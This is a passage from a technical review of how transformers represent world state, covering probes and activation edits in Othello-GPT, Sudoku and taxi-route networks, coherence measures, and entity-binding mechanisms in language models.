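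Describing discs as "mine" or "yours" suits predicting legal moves, because one rule then covers both players: a move is legal if a line of "yours" leads to a "mine". But it makes persistence more awkward to represent, because a black disc that nobody touches still switches between "mine" and "yours" at every move. A person writing an action model would probably describe discs by colour instead, so that untouched discs keep their values.

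With a linear encoding, editing becomes simple addition:

x′ = x + α d

Here x is the activation, d is the probe's direction for a fact such as "D5 is mine", and α sets the strength of the edit. When Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding such a vector at each layer, the average error fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the earlier method. When they erased a disc, the error fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

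### How much does a probe's accuracy prove?

An accuracy of 75% sounds like partial success, but it may reflect only what is easy to guess from the moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with two reference points. The *floor* is the accuracy one can reach from a simple description of the input, and the *ceiling* is the accuracy one can reach from the full input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the useful figure is the share of it that the probe recovers:

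share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello, the best possible score for predicting the board from the moves is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. As a baseline, Garg trained classifiers on who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, with no information about flips. These inputs describe the board as it would look if discs never changed colour, so the gap between the baseline score and 1 is the contribution of flips.

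| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | linear | 0.745 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| black, white, empty | nonlinear | 0.892 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| mine, theirs, empty | linear | 0.986 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe scores below the floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. The mine/theirs probe recovers 92% of the headroom above the floor, which is good evidence that the network computes them. Since both probes read the same network, a poor score may only mean that the probe's labels are badly chosen.

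The share of the headroom each probe recovers depends on the choice of floor. With only the move number and the square's position as input, the floor is 0.62, and even the linear black/white probe recovers 33% of the headroom. A baseline that estimated flips by rules of thumb would raise the floor above 0.80 and lower all three shares. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original studies did, so the probes' accuracies are conservative.

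A linear function of the input is enough to identify the empty squares, so finding them doesn't meet the "learned" condition in Li and colleagues' 2025 criteria. Nanda and colleagues found that the first layer's attention heads simply pass on which moves have occurred, and that this information alone identifies empty squares with 98.9% accuracy.

### How the network works out flips

A person follows a game by updating the previous board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this throughout a game, because it would need about one layer per move and has only eight. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) points out that the network can therefore use only partly computed versions of past boards. This rules out a separate component that takes the completed previous board and computes which discs flip.

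In networks trained on Othello moves, some attention heads attend mostly to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others to the opponent's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports both kinds even in a network with one layer. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) reports that most heads in Othello-GPT are of these kinds and that their attention hardly varies from game to game. Maar hypothesizes that these heads copy each square's colour from earlier positions.

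Other parts of the network then have to correct the squares that the latest move changed. In Maar's account, they do this with a set of rules, one for each combination of square, direction and number of discs. A rule applies if the latest move has trapped that number of "mine" discs between itself and another "yours" disc. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces one such case, in which attention in the first layer brings together the colours of three neighbouring discs and the second layer combines them with a logical AND to detect that the middle one has flipped.

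Nanda and colleagues also found a direction that encodes whether the latest move flipped a given disc. This information is close to a list of the action's effects. When they subtracted the direction for one flipped disc, the network mostly predicted the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. The average error was 0.49, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

Some of the network's rules are only approximate. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that Lin and colleagues had identified. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". But occupied squares don't guarantee a flip, so something else in the network has to correct the neuron when it is wrong.

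To find such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activity from the board, the latest move and the latest flips, using at most four yes-or-no questions. In layer 5 (counting from 0), the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a precondition for a particular move, which is a pattern that makes the move legal, such as an empty square followed by a "theirs" and then a "mine" along a diagonal.

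Switching off the neurons for one pattern affected moves that were legal because of that pattern more than moves that were legal for another reason. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% for the control pattern. The network does use these rules, but in most cases it still gave the move some probability, which suggests that it has other ways to identify legal moves.

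From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, because a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves. Edits to the encoded board still worked at that stage, with an average error of 0.11, compared with 1.99 without them. The network may first approximate the legal moves with simple rules and then refine the result using the board. Anyone who predicts its behaviour from the encoded board alone would miss the effect of those rules.

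### Why one edit is often not enough

Li and colleagues got the best results when they edited five layers in succession. An edit changes the activations only at the latest move, while those at all earlier moves still encode the real game, and the next layer's attention reads from them. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its real colour. Repeating the edit in later layers stopped this.

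Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers, and they suggest two reasons. The residual stream may still contain information from earlier layers that the edit did not change, or the network may compensate for the edit, as some language models do when researchers disable one of their parts. A second copy of the board in the same layer is a less likely explanation, because after Singh and colleagues removed the directions their probe had found in layer 5, a new linear probe scored 33%, no better than guessing among three answers.

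These edits also last only a short time. The experiments test only the prediction of the next move. At the following move, the network recomputes the board, mostly from activations that the edit didn't change, so there is no reason to expect the edit to persist.

### Several rule sets in one network

For their MetaOthello experiments, Chawla and colleagues trained networks on single games and on equal mixtures of two. They compared ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, with three variants:

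- *NoMidFlip* flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line.
- *DelFlank* removes trapped discs instead of flipping them, allows a move next to any disc of the player's own, and starts from a different position.
- *Iago* has the rules of Classic but scrambles the tokens, so that the token for C5 might stand for G2.

In networks trained on two games, board directions fitted on Classic positions could edit positions from NoMidFlip or DelFlank almost as well as directions fitted on those games. This worked for DelFlank even though its directions were only moderately similar to the Classic ones, with an average cosine of about 0.67. The directions for Iago, which uses a different move vocabulary, were unrelated to the Classic ones until the researchers rotated one set. The similarity was then 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. Applying a rotation of this kind to the activations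 for a Classic game made the network predict the corresponding Iago moves, so the network had learned a single encoding of the board for both vocabularies.

When a sequence is legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but leads to different boards, the network has to allow for either game. A small circuit in layers 4 and 5 handles this. Layer 4 marks the squares on which the two boards differ, and one attention head in layer 5 passes the signal on. Chawla and colleagues steered this circuit and measured Classic's share of the probability on moves that are legal in only one of the two games. The share was 0.48 before steering, 0.68 with steering towards Classic and 0.01 with steering towards NoMidFlip. Steering a different head in layer 5 made no difference.

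The method did not carry over to DelFlank. Random DelFlank games almost never remain legal in Classic for more than ten moves, so longer sequences that fit both games are effectively out-of-distribution. The network settled on Classic early when given these sequences. A probe for the DelFlank board was right only 67% of the time, compared with 99% for Classic. Steering in layer 5 had no effect, but steering in layer 2 moved the predictions towards DelFlank and raised the probe's accuracy to 77%. The right layer to steer can therefore depend on how common the situation was in training, and testing only ordinary sequences would not reveal this.

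The researchers tested only small networks with one architecture, trained on equal mixtures of two games. The results suggest that such networks can share an encoding of the state between rule sets and keep the choice of rules partly separate.

### Sudoku and the human vocabulary

In other games, researchers have mostly found encodings that match the squares people see. Karvonen (2024) reported one for chess, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues (2024) reported one for mazes. Mei proposed an algorithm for how chess models compute their board representation in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (2025). For Othello, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats square and colour as separate concepts and finds structure common to the individual probes, which is hidden when each square is probed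 separately.

A Sudoku player fills a 9×9 grid so that each row, column and 3×3 box contains every digit once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles. Each training sequence listed the given digits and then a program's steps towards the solution, including wrong guesses it took back. The network solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

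Linear probes for the digit in each Sudoku cell reached only about 80% accuracy. Probes for whether a row, column or box already contained a given digit were perfectly accurate in the middle layers. There are 27 such groups and nine digits, so 243 of these facts describe the position.

An action model for Sudoku could use the same facts. The preconditions for placing a 9 in a cell are that the cell is empty and that its row, column and box contain no 9. The effects are that the cell is filled and that all three now contain a 9. Later moves depend only on these facts, so it doesn't matter which cell in the row holds the 9. The network's encoding thus follows the rules of the game rather than the layout of the grid.

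The accuracy of these probes proves little by itself. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained them at the end of the list of given digits, where one can tell whether row 3 contains a 9 by counting how many of the nine possible tokens that place a 9 in row 3 have appeared. This count is a linear function of the input, so Garg's method would leave no room for improvement. The digit in each cell is just as easy to read from the input but less accessible in the network, and this difference is more informative than the probes' perfect score.

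Interventions give better evidence. Kniazev and Fijalkow changed the activations to indicate that the digit the network was about to place was already in the cell's row, column and box. Editing a single layer changed the network's top prediction in 95% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the layer. This test is easier than the Othello one, where the network's whole list of legal moves had to match the edited board.

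They also found attention heads that lower the scores of digits already present in a particular region, and 91 neurons in the last layer that each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. When the network was about to fill such a cell, switching off the cell's neurons lowered the probability of the correct placement by 0.59 on average and barely affected other such cells.

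A good way to look for a board representation is to start with the facts that the preconditions depend on, since the network needs those to predict legal moves. Someone who had looked only for cells in Sudoku, or only for black and white in Othello, would have concluded that the network represented the position poorly. The relevant facts are harder to identify when nobody has written down the rules. One alternative is a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features without human labels, but the results for Othello-GPT are not encouraging so far. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 report that found only 9 of 180 board features this way.

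Even the right probe can become unreliable as a game goes on. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied their Sudoku probes later in the solution, exact accuracy fell towards zero, although the same directions still separated true facts from false ones perfectly. The probes had learned their thresholds on nearly empty grids, where most digits are missing from most rows. Anyone monitoring the network with them would have to recalibrate them as the grid filled up. For Othello-GPT, *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses activations to detect moves that break the rules.

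## Is a state that can be decoded also a coherent one?

When a probe reads the right board from Othello-GPT's activations, we learn that the network encodes the position after that particular game, but not whether it would treat the same position the same way after a different game. That consistency makes a state useful, because anyone who knows the state can ignore the rest of the history. Two histories lead to the same state if and only if they allow the same continuations.

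### States as sets of continuations

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, makes this idea precise. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are valid after both. According to the theorem, a finite-state machine can recognise a language exactly when there are finitely many groups of equivalent histories, and the smallest such machine has one state for each group.

In the door world, valid histories fall into four groups, one for each state. The two states in which the door is shut are easy to confuse because both allow only open-door as the next action. A test that looks one action ahead therefore can't detect a network that confuses them. The shortest continuation that separates them is open-door followed by enter, which is valid only from the hall.

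*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Players drop discs into a grid with seven columns, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. If the columns are 1,000 squares high, a program that ignores the game and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore test whole continuations. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every step more than a small probability, normally 1%. For an ordered pair of histories, the *boundary* is the set of continuations that are valid after history 1 but become invalid after history 2 at their last step. The network has a boundary of its own, based on what it accepts. Comparing the two gives these measures:

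- *Compression* uses two histories that lead to the same state, so the true boundary is empty. The score is 1 if the network's boundary is also empty, and 0 otherwise.
- *Distinction* uses two histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after history 1 and rejects after history 2. Precision is the share of the network's boundary that really is valid only after history 1.

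One imaginary network, the forgetful network, tracks the door but not the person. When the door is open, it gives close-door a probability of 60%, and enter and leave 20% each. A second imaginary network, the shortcut network, tracks both, but lets the person through the door only immediately after open-door.

| | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|
| History 1 | open-door, enter, close-door, open-door | open-door, close-door |
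| History 2 | open-door, close-door, open-door, enter | open-door, enter, close-door |
| Continuation | leave | open-door, enter |
| Valid after | both | history 1 only |
| Forgetful network accepts it after | both (score 1) | both (recall 0) |
| Shortcut network accepts it after | history 1 only (score 0) | history 1 only (recall 1) |

The top-ranked action of either network is always legal, so both pass the usual test perfectly, and each fails one of the new ones.

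Larger worlds have too many continuations to list, so to measure compression, Vafa and colleagues sample 30 that the network accepts after history 1. If the network rejects any of them after history 2, the pair scores 0.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. One set of routes used the shortest path for real taxi journeys, another varied the paths with simulated traffic, and a third consisted of random walks.

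| Training routes | Top prediction legal | Location probe correct | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

(The figures of 100% are rounded.) The networks also seemed good at navigation. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new origin-destination pairs were valid, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time.

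To see what map the routes implied, the researchers reconstructed one from 6,400 rides generated by the random-walk network. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a ride made an impossible turn. The resulting map had streets that pointed the wrong way and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they took correct rides and added random errors at the same rate as the network's. This gave a much cleaner map, so the network's errors were not just random.

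They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal turns, always leaving a possible route to the destination. This table shows the percentage of valid rides when the replacements were random:

| Turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The network trained on shortest paths looked excellent on ordinary routes, but it is almost useless to a driver who misses one turn in ten.

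The network's low distinction recall is harder to interpret. Even a perfect predictor of shortest paths would score badly on this measure, because it should give almost no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination. The detour test avoids this problem because it only requires the network's own turns to be legal and to lead to the destination.

### Random games and championship games

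The two Othello networks that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 score differently on the same measures. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of each network's moves with other legal moves, 97% of the random-game network's games were still valid, but only 5% of the championship network's were.

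Strong players avoid most legal moves, so championship records rarely include what happens after a bad one. But there were also far fewer championship games than random ones. The taxi results suggest that variety matters more than quantity. The set with simulated traffic had about ten times as many routes as the set of shortest paths, but compression was no better. Only the random walks, which also passed through unlikely places, improved it greatly.

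Vafa and colleagues also gave language models logic puzzles about seating three people in three seats. A puzzle's state is the set of seating plans that the clues still allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues left only one plan. Two sets of clues that leave the same plans open also allow the same further statements, but GPT-4's judgements of which statements were possible were fully consistent across such sets for only 21% of the states tested. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters did best on this measure, at 53%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

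### A good map and an unreliable position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activations of the taxi network trained on random walks and came to a very different conclusion. They averaged the activations for each intersection and used the averages to identify where the taxi was on new rides. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. Linear probes could also predict which intersection a turn would lead to, with 89% accuracy at intersections left out of the probes' training data.

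The network uses this encoding. When researchers edited the activations in one test to move the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection next to the destination, the network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used random intersections.

The network made impossible turns because its vectors for thousands of intersections overlap. They overlap because most of their variation lies in 244 of the 1,600 available dimensions. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the vector for another intersection can become more active, and the network may produce a turn that is legal only there. Many of these mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors.

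The position signal is especially weak when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination. This almost never happened in the training rides but often happened in the rides used to reconstruct the map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Weak position signals therefore explain part of the failure, but almost a third of the pairs still failed.

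In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the activations correctly identified the shared intersection after both histories, including in the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the histories fixed and moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

On this evidence, the network has a faithful map by the encoding and causal standards but not by the behavioural one. Vafa and colleagues correctly judged its routes incoherent, but wrongly inferred that it had not recovered the street map. In the networks trained on shortest paths, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the plain version and 17% in the version with traffic, using the same averaging method. Vafa and colleagues' probes had found the location in more than 90%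 of examples for networks trained on the same data, so even whether the state can be decoded depends on the decoder and on which intersections count.

### How much does a low compression score matter?

Compression is a strict measure because a single rejected step fails the pair, and thirty continuations of 70 moves contain 2,100 steps. If rejections were independent, a rate of one in 3,000 steps would lower the score to about 0.5. The result also depends on the acceptance threshold. With a threshold of 0.01% instead of 1%, the random-walk network's compression was 0.79, and distinction was still almost perfect. Lowering the threshold much further made the network accept too much, and distinction recall fell to 0.11.

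Some of the incoherence came from too little training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. A standard transformer then scored 0.65 for compression, and 85% of its rides were valid when three quarters of its turns were replaced at random.

They also tried a training method that encourages a coherent state directly. While the transformer learns to predict the next token, a small second network learns to predict its next final-layer activation from the current one and the next token:

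ĥₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

This resembles the successor rule of an action model. If both predictions are perfect, hₜ must contain everything from the history that matters for the future. The new method raised compression to 0.71 and the share of valid rides with detours to 95%.

But better compression does not always mean better handling of detours. In Teoh and colleagues' comparison, another network, trained to predict several tokens ahead, scored only 0.32 for compression, yet 87% of its rides with detours were valid, slightly more than for the standard transformer. So the compression score partly penalises differences in probability that have little effect on where the taxi goes.

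The same idea can be applied to activations instead of outputs. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares the sets of neurons that are active after two histories. The overlap should be large when the histories lead to the same state and small when they don't. The paper argues that, by this measure, transformers that write out intermediate steps recover the underlying finite-state machine.

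### What carries over to a new task

A network might track a state well enough for the task it was trained on but not use it when learning anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for this with an *inductive-bias probe*. Despite its name, this is not a classifier that reads activations. It measures how a network generalises from a few examples:

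1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1. In the door world, {shut, hall} might get 1 and {shut, study} 0.
2. Train the network further on 100 histories with the labels of their states.
3. Ask it to label other histories.
4. Repeat with 100 sets of random labels.

A network that generalises by state should give the same label to histories that lead to the same state, and its labels for different states should be unrelated. The table shows scores for both properties, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. In the "Line" world, an agent moves along five positions. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

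| Network | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without prior training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer trained on next moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM trained on next moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

All the trained networks nearly always predicted legal moves. But in Othello, training had not made the transformer better at treating identical boards alike, and had made it worse at telling different boards apart. The trained transformer was worse at separating different boards when they had the same legal moves (0.46) than when their legal moves differed (0.63). A network with this bias in the door world would tend to treat {shut, hall} and {shut, study} as the same state.

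The Othello result doesn't show that the network fails to represent the board. Random labels suit a world whose states have nothing in common, but Othello boards share most of their squares. A network that encodes each square separately would probably give similar labels to boards that differ in one square, and the probe counts this as a failure. The test also used only 210 openings, all made from the same ten moves in different orders. In the same study, what the transformer trained on Othello moves had learned about the board clearly helped with a new task. It learned to tell which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer without prior training.

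States grouped by their legal moves can also remain distinguishable. The taxi network groups intersections this way, and Beckmann and colleagues could still identify nearly all of them.

The results for planets are harder to explain away. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as one proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)).

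A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the network could not have worked out the mass from the positions, and the researchers therefore included two correct force values from every test orbit. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from the same data. A network needs only the shape of the path to predict an orbit, and this one had apparently not learned the more general law that explains the orbit.

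### Many local rules

In 2024 Lin and colleagues proposed that Othello-GPT updates its board with a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each concern a small part of the board. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. In three of the layers, they found neurons that detect about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. They could not rule out that the network also contains a more compact procedure. Vafa and colleagues cite this work to support their view that the network relies on heuristics instead of the state.

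But we should expect many local rules from a network that works in parallel. A programmer might check for legal moves with a short loop over every square and direction. A network with eight layers can't run a long loop, so it has to carry out many of the checks side by side. Its neurons would look like hundreds of separate rules even if together they did exactly the same as the loop. The number of rules matters less than whether they give the right answer in combination, and for the network trained on random games they nearly always do, as its compression score of 0.98 shows.

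But they are not perfect. *From States to Dynamics* reports that the total probability this network gives to illegal moves increases during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The rules sometimes conflict, so someone who knows all of them still has to work out which ones apply in an unusual position and which will prevail.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that general mechanisms operate alongside simple heuristics rather than replacing them. They consider this important for trust, since finding a sound mechanism in a network does not guarantee that the mechanism produced a given answer.

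### Predicting behaviour after rare histories

If a network treats all histories that lead to the same state alike, a tester needs only one history for each state. In the door world, checking four actions in each of four states would cover traces of every length. Without coherence, the results of those 16 checks might not hold for other histories.

Tests on ordinary histories include few of the cases where coherence breaks down. Situations at least 40 moves into a taxi ride and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.4% of situations on rides like the training data, but 32% in Beckmann and colleagues' detour test. A network could fail in most of these situations and still look nearly perfect on ordinary rides.

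Testers can create unusual histories by choosing legal actions at random, as *Chess-World-Model* (2026) does to test whether networks can reconstruct a chess position from the moves. But random choices can miss the worst cases. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) used programs that choose legal chess moves to expose a network's errors, starting from openings in the network's training data. For most of the networks, at least one of these programs succeeded almost every time. The taxi network trained on random walks also did worse when detours targeted its weaknesses. With three quarters of its turns replaced, 74% of rides were valid when the replacements were random, and 51% when they were the legal turns it had ranked lowest.

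## How do language models follow changes described in text?

The networks in the game and taxi experiments each learned one small world from a large set of examples. A language model may have to answer questions about a world described in only a few sentences. It must link each fact in those sentences to the right object and then account for later changes. Researchers have worked out in some detail how models make these links. The findings about changes are newer and suggest that models often answer correctly without ever updating a state.

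### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed a task that many later studies have used. A passage lists the contents of some boxes and then describes changes, and the model has to complete a sentence about one box. Here is a short example:

> The key is in Box 0, the lamp is in Box 1, and the spoon and the ring are in Box 2. Put the comb into Box 1. Remove the ring from Box 2. Move the key from Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the …

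The correct answer is the lamp, the comb and the key. This is a plain STRIPS action model in which the atoms are facts such as "the ring is in Box 2". Putting adds an atom, removing deletes one, and moving does both. The full task has seven boxes with up to three objects each and as many as 12 changes, with a question about every box after every change.

Kim and Schuster built the task because an earlier result was weaker than it looked. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas trained probes to read the contents of seven beakers from a model's activations, and the probes were right about 75% of the time. But 62.7% of the beakers still had their original contents, and another 24.9% had ended up empty, which can be inferred from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". On the remaining 12.4%, the probes were right only 3.1% of the time.

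On the new task, GPT-3 mostly repeated the original contents of the box. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on code, did better. One version correctly listed the full contents in more than a quarter of cases even after seven changes to the same box. Kim and Schuster suggested that training on code helps because following a program requires keeping track of its variables, and *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) found supporting evidence in other model families.

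However, numbered boxes are an unnatural subject. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) used stories instead and found that models with fewer than a billion parameters could track entities, though the boxes results had suggested that much larger models were needed. People given the same task also made many mistakes. A low score on the boxes task may therefore reflect the format as much as the model's ability.

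### How a model links an object to its box

Suppose a passage says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to represent more than two people and two countries, because it also needs to know which belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models mark the members of each pair with matching vectors. The activation at the k-th country is roughly a sum:

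activation = f(country) + b(k)

The first term depends on the country, and the second, a marker, depends only on the pair. The activation at a person's name has the same form. To answer the question, the model searches for the country whose marker matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30B by adding and subtracting vectors to swap the two countries' markers. The share of correct answers fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Swapping the people's markers had the same effect. When they swapped both, the two errors cancelled and at least 97% of answers were correct. Adding random vectors changed almost nothing.

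Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how a model uses such links in the boxes task. They studied Llama-7B on passages without any changes and found 72 attention heads that do the work in four steps:

1. Where the passage first names the box, some heads collect information about that clause.
2. Where the question names the box again, other heads look back to the first mention and pick up the object's place in the list.
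3. At the last word of the question, a third group fetches this place.
4. In later layers, a fourth group uses the place to attend to the object and copy its name.

When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the group they were studying with its average, the model still got 66% of the answers right, the same as the complete model. To check what the heads in the group pass on, they took those heads' activations from a passage with a question about the third box and inserted them into a passage with a question about the first. The model then named the third object in the second passage, so the heads had carried over "third" and not the name of an object.

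*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar procedure in much larger models, up to Llama-3.1-405B. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model attaches an order marker to each drink, and when it reads the question, it builds a copy of the marker it needs. Attention then matches the copy with the original and fetches the drink's name.

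One of their experiments separates the marker for a drink's position in the story from the drink's name. The original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the answer is coffee. A second story uses different drinks, and the answer is tea, the first one mentioned. The researchers copied the activations at the last word of the second story into Llama-3-70B as it processed the original. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the activations already contained the name. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the answer to neither story. At that depth the activations contained only the marker for the first drink, which the model used to look up the name in the original story.

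Order markers become unreliable in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists of 20 linked groups, such as people and what they love. In the middle of the list, the order marker alone explained only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from neighbouring groups. Models supplement the order marker in two ways. One uses the word in the question. When asked what Ann loves, the model looks for the group that contains "Ann". The other uses a pointer to the answer. Models need this pointer when the answer comes first in its group, as in "Who loves pie?" after "Ann loves pie", because the activation at "Ann" can't contain a word that comes later.

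Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w₁ × N(i; p, σ) + w₂ × [i = q] + w₃ × [i = r]

Here p is the group the order marker indicates, q is the group that contains the word in the question, and r is the group the pointer indicates. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve around p, widest for groups in the middle of the list. In an ordinary passage, p, q and r are the same group. The researchers made them differ by inserting activations from other passages, then compared the formula's predictions with the model's probabilities. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula scored 0.95. A formula with only an exact order marker scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability.

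With this formula, one can predict that a model will make more mistakes in the middle of a long list, and which wrong answers are likely. But the passages so far have described situations in which nothing changes.

### When does the model work out the changes?

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, investigated passages with changes. They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B and repeated many of the tests on Llama-3.1-70B. They first asked when the model works out the contents of a box, and considered two possibilities:

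- It updates the contents of all the boxes as it reads, so by the end it has the complete state.
- It waits until the question names a box, and only then gathers what it needs for that box.

Researchers trained two sets of probes on the activations at the last word of the question. The *global* probes predicted which of the seven boxes, if any, each object was in. The *local* probes predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question. For objects mentioned in the passage, the global probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The local probes were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

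The gap is a little less impressive than these figures suggest. Most of the objects in a passage are not in the box in question, so a probe that always answered "no" would also beat guessing. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were in it. Similar probes did much worse at the end of each instruction, before the question. They found 29% of the objects in the box just mentioned, and only 13% of their positive answers were right.

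The model may combine all the changes at once after it has read the question, rather than carrying them out one by one with a few layers for each. If it went one by one, an early layer in the example above would show Box 1 with only the lamp, a later one would add the comb, and a still later one the key. Probes for these earlier states should then work best in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues trained such probes and found that they peaked at about the same depth as the probes for the final state and were less accurate. This would be expected if the model combines the changes at once and the earlier states merely resemble the final one.

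Neither result rules out every kind of running record. The global probes were linear and read a single position, and linear probes for "black" and "white" also failed on Othello-GPT even though the network encoded the board. But both results are consistent with a backward search that starts only when the model reads the question. The models seem to follow a cruder rule than an exact search of this kind, which would always give the right answer here.

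### Adding and removing objects

The model processes "put the comb into Box 1" much as it processes an original description such as "the comb is in Box 1." Tang and colleagues traced the attention heads involved and found the same four groups of roles that Prakash and colleagues had described in 2024. The heads in the first two steps were mostly different but did similar work, and both kinds of sentence passed on the object's location through nearly the same directions in the activations.

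Removal is harder to study because its effect is that the model doesn't name an object. The researchers compared how highly CodeLlama ranked an object as the next word with and without a sentence that removed it. The extra sentence made the model more likely to name almost any object in the passage, but the increase was smallest for the removed object, so it fell behind the others. It also fell behind, though not as far, when the question was about a different box.

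To find out how this happens, they trained probes on the words of each instruction. For every pair of an object and a box, the probe had to tell whether the object was there, had been removed, or had never been there. In "remove the ring from Box 2", the probes could read the removal both at "ring" and at the box number. The researchers then erased the information by subtracting from the activation everything that lay along the probe's directions:

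h′ = h − Ph

where P projects an activation h onto those directions. When they did this at the object's name in an early layer, the model listed the removed object again. When they did it at the box number, nothing happened.

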